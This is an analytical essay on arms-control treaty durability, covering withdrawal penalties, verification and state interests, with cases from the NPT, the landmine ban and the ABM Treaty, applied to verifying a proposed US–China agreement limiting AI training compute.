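North Korea's departure from the NPT is an obvious test of whether penalties keep states in a treaty. Its first attempt to leave, in 1993, brought it benefits. It halted that withdrawal and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material, which it then stood to lose by leaving.

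In November 2002, the United States and its partners suspended the oil deliveries after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled international inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. Cutting off the oil punished suspected cheating, but it also removed part of North Korea's incentive to stay. A penalty already in force deters withdrawal only if the state can end it by staying.

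The UN Security Council did not impose sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme until October 2006, when it passed Resolution 1718. By then North Korea had carried out its first nuclear test, and more than three years had passed since it announced its exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the resolution as a precedent for acting against a state that has already left a treaty, but concede that the consequences were not enough to stop North Korea's programme.

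When North Korea withdrew from the NPT, its reactor and plutonium were on its own territory, and the treaty gave the other parties no asset to seize. MIRI's rule on removing or disabling chips is meant to address this kind of gap. But a government that had expelled inspectors would hardly have let them supervise the dismantling of its programme.

The case shows that penalties can fail against a state that badly wants what an accord forbids, but not that they usually fail. The NPT has about 190 parties and has lost one. Fear of the consequences may have kept others in, or most of them may never have wanted a bomb, and the number of departures does not show which. India, Pakistan and Israel did want nuclear weapons, and they acquired them without joining the treaty.

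### Exit costs and the decision to join

A state that expects to be trapped may refuse to sign. The earlier example of easy exit can show how much this matters. In it, a government expects to gain 10 if conditions stay good, sees a 30% chance that they turn bad, and loses 20 if its partner leaves while conditions are still good. The table is also based on the assumption that the partner becomes less likely to leave as exit becomes more costly for both.

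| Cost of leaving if conditions turn bad | Chance that the partner leaves | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | +0.25 |
| 12 | 5% | +2.35 |
| 25 | 0% | −0.5 |

With these invented numbers, a moderate penalty for leaving makes the accord more attractive to the government than an easy exit does, but a severe penalty keeps it from joining.

*The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023) describes this tension in nuclear arms control. Negotiators want reductions that nobody can undo, but governments and legislatures want to be able to respond if the world becomes more dangerous, so they insist on withdrawal clauses or end dates. The article argues that most states would not sign without them. It examines six agreements and finds, "somewhat unexpectedly", that the more flexible ones were more durable.

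One of the six, the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, supports the paradox well. It shows that a commitment that is hard to undo can also be hard to carry out. The United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, mostly by turning it into reactor fuel, which would have been very hard to reverse. The American fuel plant ran far over budget, and Washington decided to dilute the plutonium and bury it instead. Russia objected that buried plutonium could be recovered, and suspended the agreement in 2016.

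The wider finding is weaker. Of the six agreements, the article counts only the Biological Weapons Convention as still in force and working relatively well. That convention has the same kind of withdrawal clause as the INF Treaty, which collapsed, so the clause cannot explain why one outlived the other. The Soviet Union also ran a large secret biological weapons programme for most of the convention's first two decades, and a state that can cheat undetected has little need to leave.

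MIRI's draft deals with the paradox by penalizing countries that stay out as well as those that withdraw. The table treats staying out as worth zero. If outsiders lost access to AI chips and faced possible attack, staying out might be worth −5, and even an accord worth −0.5 would be the better choice. This could work on most countries once the United States and China had joined. It doesn't explain why those two would sign in the first place, since no coalition could impose such penalties on either of them while both remained outside. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

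After explaining why the agreement needs barriers to withdrawal, Scher and colleagues at MIRI write that "in practice, this is challenging" and then discuss North Korea. In the annotated draft, they also acknowledge that they are "not well-versed in international law" and that many of their numbers are guesses that need further study.

Scher and colleagues also sketch a hypothetical, gradual route to the agreement. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and exchanges of information, and later negotiate limits on training and test ways of verifying them. The full agreement, with Article XV, would come after that. Both governments would know more about whether they could detect cheating before they accepted terms that made it so hard to leave.

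## The case that verification keeps agreements alive

Penalties for leaving an accord do nothing about a member that stays in and cheats, which people who put verification first consider the greater danger. A government that cannot tell whether its rival is complying has to plan for cheating, and may start cheating itself or leave before it falls too far behind. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. A pact that gave both governments this confidence would not require them to trust each other.

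### How checking could make an accord last

Verification deters cheating, because a secret violation is worth attempting only if it is likely to succeed before anyone notices. It also lets a government prove that it is complying. A denial alone is weak evidence, because a government that was cheating would deny it too, but that government could not safely open its sites and records.

Inspection helps the parties tell violations from alarming signs with innocent causes. Suppose an accord limits AI training, and a power meter at a Chinese data centre records far more electricity use than the declared work should need. If American inspectors can visit, they may find a faulty cooling system, and the accord carries on. Without a visit, officials in Washington who already dislike the accord will cite the reading as proof of a secret training run, and nobody will be able to refute them.

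Verification supplies the evidence for responding to a real violation. A state that wants to suspend a treaty over a material breach has to show that one occurred, and its allies will hesitate to join sanctions if they have only its word. Notice periods such as Finke's four months also depend on members being able to see what others are doing.

Good evidence can also make a crisis happen sooner. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, analysed samples from North Korea and concluded that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency asked to inspect two more sites, and North Korea responded in March 1993 by giving its first notice of withdrawal from the NPT.

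### The record since 1817

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, sorts 128 arms control agreements by how the parties check compliance. The agreements come from a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament and, despite the paper's title, date from 1817 to 2021. The team did the work during a two-day research sprint at the university in April 2026.

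The scale has four levels. "Verified compliance" means that an independent body, such as the IAEA, has access rights and can confirm what states report. "Demonstrated compliance" means that states report on themselves and nobody checks the reports. "Consultation" lets parties raise concerns but has no binding procedure. The lowest level covers agreements with no oversight. The Council of Europe's AI convention would probably count as demonstrated compliance and the new incident channel between Washington and Beijing as consultation.

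The largest group of agreements, nearly 40%, had no oversight. States concluded 17 new verified agreements in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START. Tefera and colleagues attribute the decline to politics. In their view, states accept independent inspection when they are highly vulnerable to one another but also have some mutual trust, and those conditions disappeared as post-Cold War optimism faded.

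The study counts agreements but does not compare how long those at each level lasted, so it cannot show that verification prolongs them. Some agreements also need little oversight. The 1817 agreement between Britain and the United States to limit their warships on the Great Lakes is still in force without inspectors, and warships on a lake are easy to see. The top category also includes the INF Treaty, which does not strictly fit the category's definition because Americans and Soviets inspected each other.

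A second project from the same sprint seems at first to point the other way. In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification, giving most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. The four highest scores went to START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons (59), New START (57), the INF Treaty (54) and the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme (49). None of the four still operates. The Biological Weapons Convention (19), the Antarctic Treaty (17) and a treaty banning nuclear weapons from the seabed (14) are all still in force.

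States insist on strong checks where cheating would be tempting and dangerous, and agreements about such weapons are fragile anyway. By contrast, hardly any government wants to put nuclear weapons on the seabed. The pattern therefore does not mean that verification shortens an agreement's life. The scores also depend a good deal on judgement. For example, the Antarctic Treaty ranks low although it gives observers access to any station at any time.

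The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 even though IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's nuclear limits. Trump objected to what the deal allowed. Inspections can settle a dispute over whether a party is complying, but they do little to keep a government in an agreement when it thinks the terms are too weak.

### When inspection reveals too much

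Verification may also prevent accords from being signed at all. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals rarely avoid the expense of an arms race by agreeing on the same balance of power without building the weapons. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but a state can remove that fear by allowing inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors learn more than whether the state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

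In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches and may respond by arming or going to war. An accord has to meet a transparency requirement, which, leaving out a discount for delay, is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the two states' combined gain from the accord, G is what the cheat gains by succeeding rather than facing punishment, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the most the cheat can lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is detected. The right side is the cheat's expected gain.

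Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 20%, S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. The right side is then 5 and the left side is 2 + 8τ, so the accord holds only if τ, the chance of detection, is at least 37.5%. If satellites and spies provide only a 20% chance, the accord needs inspections.

A security requirement also limits how much inspectors may see. A state will not admit them if they would learn so much that their own government would do better by attacking or racing ahead than by keeping the accord. Suppose inspections reach that point once they can detect 60% of efforts to build the forbidden weapon. Any detection rate between 37.5% and 60% would then support an accord. But if the weapon were more decisive, with G at 50, the required rate would rise to 87.5%. No level of inspection would satisfy both requirements, and the two states would race even though both would be better off with limits.

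Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, some level of monitoring would always make an accord possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Their model has no false alarms. They say that a modest rate of false alarms would make little difference, but that a high rate would make accords harder to sustain, because a state that complied might still be punished.

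Their most striking case is Iraq, where Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the weapons also handled Saddam's personal security, the inspectors wanted to enter palaces where he lived, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while Washington was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the invasion in 2003.

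Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. Civilian factories could switch to making military aircraft, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed how low its military stocks had fallen, and no agreement followed. The Washington Naval Treaty may therefore have owed its relative success to the visibility of battleships as well as to its ban on early exit. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but reached agreement in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks once satellites could count missile silos.

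Archives and memoirs support the claim that governments worried about exposure in all these cases, but it is harder to establish that the worry was decisive. Other scholars think domestic politics was the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic opponents are powerful largely because neither side will accept monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy the other's hawks.

Their theory is mainly about why states do not sign, but it also applies to how long accords last, because both requirements must still hold years after signature. An initially stable accord could fail if the forbidden weapon became more valuable or inspections began to reveal more, and both could easily happen with AI.

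### Measurements that answer only yes or no

The trade-off eases if a measurement reveals whether a party is complying and nothing else. For the INF Treaty, American negotiators devised a sensor at a factory exit that could identify a banned missile without showing the details of permitted ones. In the late 1990s, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment to measure the radiation from a container and show only a green or red light, depending on whether the contents matched a declared type of weapons material. No treaty has used it. Both sides have to trust such a device, and the host may fear that it secretly records more than the light shows, while the inspectors may fear that the host has rigged it.

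Coe and Vaynman suggest another solution, a third-party monitor that sees everything but reports only whether a state is complying. The states must then believe that the monitor is impartial and that no rival has infiltrated it, which Iraq could not believe.

An article in Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and show another party the result. The methods also prove that the right program ran on the right data, without revealing that data. The idea has support in China as well. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that developers can already prove facts about a model to outsiders without revealing its weights (the numbers that training produces) or its data.

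### How states might check AI commitments

Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no equivalent measurement for AI could detect harmful behaviour before it happens. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore focus on chips, which are physical, expensive and made by few companies.

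Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write that a verifier has to establish that the work a country declares is what it says it is, and that there is no undeclared work, either at known data centres or on hidden chips. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum published in November 2026, examines how the United States and China could do this. It describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches as complementary, and notes that the mechanisms vary in maturity. The methods in earlier studies can be grouped the same way, if oversight means people with access, proof means evidence that a verifier can test by computation, and infrastructure means the chips and data centres themselves.

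Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspections could start immediately if governments allowed them. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are also fairly simple and have precedents. According to Baker and colleagues, how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that company reports cannot replace such checks.

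Inspectors who count chips do not learn what the chips are computing, and by a rough estimate a site could reach a training limit within a week. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a site with 5,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft agreement in about six days. To rule out a single forbidden run over a year, a verifier would have to account for more than 98% of the site's computing time.

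A data centre could keep a register of everything its chips do, and the verifier could re-run a sample of the work to see whether the results match. This has to be done somewhere the verifier can't steal the model. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a data centre that both sides have inspected and that can run such computations privately. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing of this kind "a tall order". A similar arrangement could let one country test another's model for dangerous abilities, using chips that run only code both sides have approved. Minimal versions of this are close to available, but existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state, and researchers are still learning how to test models reliably.

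Devices attached to existing chips could record the data passing between them, or measure power use to estimate how much computing took place. Chips could also log their own activity, or report their location by timing signals to servers around the world, but a government that extracted a chip's secret key could fake that chip's location. A simpler method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. In one example from Scher and Thiergart, 128 chips would have fast links to one another but very slow links to the outside, enough to send text to users but not to join a large training run spread over many sites.

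The pilots are small. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is testing network taps and re-computation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The post also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks the verification equipment and publishes its findings, including the failures.

| Method | What it would check | How ready it is |
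|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | Where declared chips are | Usable now, given access |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any rule | Usable soon; effectiveness uncertain |
| Satellites and spying | Large sites, power supply, some secret activity | In use; poor at showing what chips compute |
| Limits on connections between chips | Whether chips can join a large training run | Needs minor changes to existing technology, and physical access |
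| Network taps and re-running work | Whether declared work is genuine | Pilots on single racks |
| Power meters and other sensors | Total computing used | Unsolved technical problems |
| Security features inside chips | Location and activity | Some versions common; not secure enough against states |
| Private testing of models | Whether the tested model is the real one, and what it can do | Basic versions only; testing itself is immature |

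Some checks may arrive sooner because governments want them for other purposes. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to confirm where exported American chips are, who uses them and for what. They think these methods could be in place in about a year and could also help monitor international agreements. But a treaty would also have to cover chips that China makes itself, and exporters can't require checks on those as a condition of sale.

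Harack and colleagues estimate which kinds of agreement states could verify. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss. They find that states could already verify the pooling of resources in a joint institution, which favours the proposals for a CERN for AI. States cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. For detailed rules on AI weapons, verifiability would improve only from "very limited" to "limited", because the devices are mobile and militaries will not let rivals inspect them. Scher and Thiergart also write that the vast majority of their verification methods need years of research before states can use them.

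Baker and colleagues raise a further difficulty that better equipment would not solve. A verifier might confirm that every training run stayed below a limit without knowing whether the limit still prevents anything dangerous. If new algorithms produced the same abilities with a tenth of the computing power, every party could comply and prove it while building the systems the accord was meant to stop. The parties would then have to agree on a lower limit, and a party that refused could end the accord without having cheated.

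## The case that interests decide and clauses matter little

People who argue for easy exits, costly exits or inspections assume that the terms of an accord affect how long it lasts. Sceptics reply that the terms hardly matter, because governments leave once an agreement stops suiting them. They would say that the United States left the ABM Treaty because it had decided to build missile defences, and that stricter exit terms could only have delayed its withdrawal. They still have to explain why states obey most of their treaties, including many that carry no penalty for breaking them.

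### Treaties that require little

In the early 1990s, Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and other scholars argued that states generally comply with treaties without any threat of punishment. They mostly blamed failures to comply on vague wording, a lack of capacity, or social and economic changes beyond a state's control. They recommended consultation and technical help.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that high compliance may only show that states sign treaties they will find easy to keep. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She counts few mistakes at concerts there and in a district that has made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But the orchestras that rehearse less may be playing easier pieces.

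Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a state would have built 100 missiles anyway, a limit of 100 has no depth, while a limit of 60 makes it give up 40. Perfect compliance with the limit of 100 is no evidence that the state would obey the limit of 60. Similarly, Washington and Beijing could use their AI incident channel faithfully for years without showing that they would obey a limit on training, because the channel restrains neither country's AI development.

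Downs and colleagues use an example of two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty to illustrate why deep agreements are difficult. Deeper tariff cuts increase both countries' gains from keeping the treaty, but the gain from cheating grows faster. If one country cheats, the other drops the treaty for a set number of periods. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if this punishment lasts two periods, but one that cuts them by more than about 37% cannot hold even if the punishment lasts forever. The exact figures depend on the payoffs in the example, but deeper agreements need heavier punishments wherever the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from complying.

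Many arms agreements were shallow on this measure. The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze launchers for intercontinental missiles while the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. The second agreement, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites for the success of the first talks, but the low demands probably helped too. Downs and colleagues find the same shallowness in the Montreal Protocol, which Finke cites as a success. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting gases came before states had ratified it.

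The treaties signed around the end of the Cold War are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. START I cut launchers and bombers by about 30% and warheads by 40%, and the INF Treaty abolished a whole class of missile, yet neither had much provision for enforcement. They answer that these cuts look deep only against the plans of a Soviet system that no longer existed. This answer works better for START I, signed months before the Soviet Union dissolved, than for the INF Treaty, signed in 1987. Depth is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty.

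Downs and colleagues think that deeper agreements need better enforcement, not that a treaty's terms are useless. They point out that when governments deepened their trade commitments in the 1990s, they also made it much easier for members of the World Trade Organization to retaliate against violations. This supports people who want to penalise withdrawal as much as it supports the sceptics. The sceptics' conclusion follows only if governments also fail to carry out the punishments they threaten. The Washington Naval Treaty provides some evidence of this. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics held officials back from responding to the ones they knew about.

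### Which weapons states give up

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) argue that the success of arms control depends on its desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how states weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, which includes cruelty, harm to civilians and danger to stability. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply with it and check on one another, and how many countries have to take part.

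Lamberth and Scharre illustrate desirability mainly by contrasting nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, but states have come much closer to abolishing chemical weapons, which have less military and political value. They conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. They also find that an agreement's legal status seems to make little difference. Armies used poison gas in the First World War despite binding treaties, while some informal understandings have lasted.

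The bombing of cities in 1940 shows why feasibility matters as well. Hitler initially held back from bombing British cities because he feared retaliation, not because of international law. In August, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then launched the Blitz, ending the restraint. Both sides still feared retaliation, but this shared interest was not enough to preserve a rule that a navigational error could break.

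### How often states leave international organisations

The political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) have gathered the broadest evidence on why states leave, which they summarise in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* Using news archives and other records, they found 488 exits since 1914 across 198 countries and 534 organisations. About four-fifths were withdrawals and the rest were suspensions, in which an organisation excluded a member. There were 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no increase in recent years. Helfer's total was much higher because he counted exits from all kinds of multilateral treaties, whereas this dataset covers only treaty-based organisations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings.

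States were more likely to leave when their preferred policies had moved away from those of other members, and when their power was declining relative to others. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute the second finding to bargaining. A declining state presses its demands now because it will have less influence later, while a rising state can wait. Meyer may still be right that rising states bargain for easy exits, even if declining states are more likely to use them.

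Nationalism and populism were not consistent causes of withdrawal. States were also no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement or great authority than to leave weaker ones. This supports the sceptics because it suggests that an organisation's design matters less than its members' politics. But tough enforcement is different from a strict withdrawal clause, so the finding does not show whether exit terms matter.

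By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave an organisation, and about half of the states that do leave later return. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas therefore treat withdrawal mainly as a state's last attempt to change an organisation it still wants something from.

### Five states leave the landmine ban

Recent exits from the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, provide stronger evidence for the sceptics. The treaty's withdrawal clause is stricter than most. According to the text published by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, a departing state must give six months' notice and fully explain its reasons. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict ends.

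In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly called for their countries to leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, and Finland later joined them (Ukrinform, *Lithuania officially withdraws from Ottawa Convention banning anti-personnel mines*). The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025 and the others in early 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty (Abramson, 2026).

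All five governments cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines widely in Ukraine. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), a case study of Finland by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, gives most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, drawn from the war in Ukraine. It also lists political changes in Finland and the United States, and Finland's population and economy, as factors. Finland now plans to acquire a million mines, according to *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026).

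Two years before the five governments gave notice of withdrawal, Lamberth and Scharre listed the landmine ban among the successes of arms control, partly because it allowed no exceptions. Its text was the same in 2025, but the five governments had come to see mines as more valuable.

The Mine Ban Treaty's bar on leaving during a war kept Ukraine legally bound but did not stop it from using mines. Ukraine announced on 18 July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, but in December the other parties ruled that the treaty allows no suspension, as Norwegian People's Aid reported in *States Parties Affirm*. The annual Landmine Monitor report found that Ukraine had been using mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

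The treaty still has 162 parties. Few of them face a threat like the one the five described, so their staying is weak evidence that the treaty keeps them from leaving.

### The American withdrawals

The United States reviewed its memberships more systematically. In February 2025 Trump ordered a review, to be finished within 180 days, of every intergovernmental organisation the country belonged to (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025, summarising their book *Exit from International Organizations*). On 7 January 2026 he announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, in a memorandum whose title described them as "Contrary to the Interests of the United States".

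The number 66 overstates the change, because the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations and only a handful of them, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, were on the list. Most of the other bodies outside the UN were coalitions, funds and programmes. The list also included the UN University, which has no member states. Trump did not propose to leave the UN itself, where the United States has a veto in the Security Council, or the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas observe that the government chose to leave smaller bodies in which it had less influence and whose work did not match its policies.

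This selection fits the sceptical view well. However, the United States was already leaving some larger organisations under separate decisions. It has left the World Health Organization and is due to leave UNESCO, for the third time, on 31 December 2026. The Biden administration had rejoined UNESCO in 2023, partly to keep China from gaining influence there while the United States was absent.

### How an agreement changes what its members want

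The main reply to the sceptics is that a state's interests depend partly on the agreement itself. Each side of an arms treaty values the other's restraint, which might not exist without the treaty. Members may also give up options that are expensive to recover. For example, the Ottawa Convention bans storing mines as well as using them, so states that leave have to buy or make new ones. Lamberth and Scharre add that domestic institutions in democracies can keep a government complying for a while even after an enemy has broken the rules.

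Leaving can also damage a state's interests elsewhere. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, political-risk firms are more likely to downgrade a country after it leaves an organisation, other states are less likely to sign treaties with it, and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the Security Council. Some of this may have other causes, since states that leave are often already at odds with the other members.

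Exit terms also affect timing, which can decide the outcome. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail. It won lower costs, particularly in comparison with China, and cancelled the withdrawal before the waiting period ended. In July 2020 it gave the World Health Organization a year's notice, but a presidential election fell within that year, and Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal after taking office in January 2021. Donald Trump gave notice again in January 2025, with no presidential election due within the year, and the withdrawal took effect a year later while he was still in office.

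The effect of a withdrawal depends partly on who leaves. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) casts doubt on the idea that withdrawals generally end organisations, though the pair's later work finds a higher risk when founding members leave. A powerful state's departure can also prompt others to leave. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more countries had followed by 2017.

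### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

If sceptics infer a state's interests from its decision to stay or leave, their view can't be disproved, because either decision counts as proof. A fair test has to measure interests before the decision, for example from military threats or voting records, and then look for conduct that would differ if clauses mattered.

| What to observe | If interests alone decide | If exit terms matter |
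|---|---|---|
| Date of withdrawal | Soon after a change in threat, power or government | Often soon after a ban on leaving ends |
| Announced withdrawals | Governments cancel them equally often under short and long notice | Governments cancel them more often under long notice |
| Conduct during the notice period | States start forbidden work once they have decided to leave | States wait until they are legally free |
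| A state that may not leave | It stops complying anyway | It continues to comply |

The landmine cases give mixed results. Lithuania's defence ministry planned to start negotiations on buying or making mines only after the withdrawal took effect, according to Ukrinform, so the notice period seems to have delayed them. Ukraine did not wait, but it was fighting an invasion, and a state in a milder crisis might have obeyed the clause. The ban on leaving in wartime may make exits less likely during a war, but it also gives a government that fears invasion a reason to withdraw before one starts. All five departing states left in peacetime, though nothing in their stated reasons shows that the ban influenced them.

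A larger test would need a record of announced withdrawals, including the cancelled ones that Helfer left out, and the notice period for each. Negotiators tend to set longer notice periods where defection is tempting, so it would be better to compare one government's decisions, made at the same time, about organisations with different withdrawal terms.

The American list of January 2026 comes close to this, because one government announced dozens of exits on the same day. But most of the bodies on it are not formal organisations with member states, and most international organisations have waiting periods of only six months to a year, which would end long before another president takes office in January 2029.

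## The ABM Treaty: six months' notice and a change of aims

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty had unlimited duration, but its supreme-interests clause let either the United States or the Soviet Union leave on six months' notice. Neither did so for almost thirty years. By 2001 the United States wanted a defence that the treaty forbade, and it gave notice.

### Why two rivals limited their defences

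President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It barred both countries from defending their whole territory against long-range ballistic missiles, or laying the groundwork for such a defence. Each could have two small defence sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptor missiles per site. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and dismantled the system there in 1975.

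Other articles lengthened the breakout time, which is how long a party would need to gain a forbidden capability after it stopped complying. Article V banned developing and testing, as well as deploying, systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Article VI barred the parties from upgrading other missiles and radars to counter long-range missiles. It also required any new early-warning radar to be on the edge of the country and face outwards.

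Both governments limited defences because each relied on its ability to retaliate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side has 1,000 warheads and that a surprise attack would destroy 90 percent of them. The 100 survivors are enough to deter the attack. If the attacker builds 90 interceptors that each stop one warhead, only 10 get through. To land 100 again, the victim needs 190 survivors, so it must start with 1,900 warheads, 900 more than before. The attacker then has a reason to build more interceptors.

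Defences could also make a crisis more dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's 2002 report *National Missile Defense* sets out Russian officials' reasoning. A country with good defences might believe it could strike first and then intercept the few missiles that came back. Its rival, knowing this, might launch before losing its own forces. If defences were limited, both sides could safely accept cuts in their missiles.

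### Satellites and a commission

Under Article XII, each side monitored the other with its own national technical means, such as satellites, and neither had to admit inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. The main limits suited this kind of monitoring, because a satellite can count launchers around Moscow and see which way a large radar faces, but it cannot easily show whether a small interceptor could stop a long-range missile.

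Article XIII created a Standing Consultative Commission, in which delegations from both countries discussed doubts about compliance, supplied information voluntarily and considered amendments. The commission had no power to impose sanctions (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017), but it settled many questions. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig, 2000) describes how the two sides dealt with ambiguous Soviet activities by agreeing on definitions, such as what counted as testing a missile or radar "in ABM mode". Each Soviet activity that the Americans questioned either stopped or turned out, after more information, to be less worrying, according to a history of the treaty reprinted by Russian Life (2008), but this was no longer true in the 1980s.

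### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood more than 450 miles from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory, according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report of the time. Besides warning of an attack, a radar deep inside a country may be able to track incoming warheads and guide interceptors towards them, so American officials feared the Soviet Union was preparing a nationwide defence.

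The Soviet government replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) draws on a book by two former Soviet experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. In their account, the military needed early warning of missiles from the northeast, but a lawful site such as Norilsk, in the far north, had brutal weather and no infrastructure to support construction. Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk because it was cheaper, and used space tracking as a cover story. Soviet officials acknowledged in an internal note of December 1986 that the radar contradicted Article VI.

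The United States pressed the matter in the Commission and elsewhere for more than five years without success. Meanwhile, it had its own reasons to dislike the treaty. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a defence based partly in space. In 1985 his administration announced a "broad" interpretation, under which the treaty allowed the development and testing of defences that used new physical principles. The Soviet Union objected, but Podvig mainly credits the US Senate with defeating this interpretation, because it refused to let a president reinterpret a treaty without its consent.

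Reagan therefore had a Soviet violation to cite and a programme that the treaty obstructed, and he could have left on six months' notice. To remove that option, Soviet negotiators proposed at the 1986 Reykjavik summit that neither side withdraw for ten years. In July 1988 they offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*).

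At a review of the treaty in Geneva that August, American officials instead demanded that the Soviets dismantle the radar and said new nuclear arms agreements would be impossible until they did. The officials also considered declaring the radar a material breach, which would have given the United States a second legal way out of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

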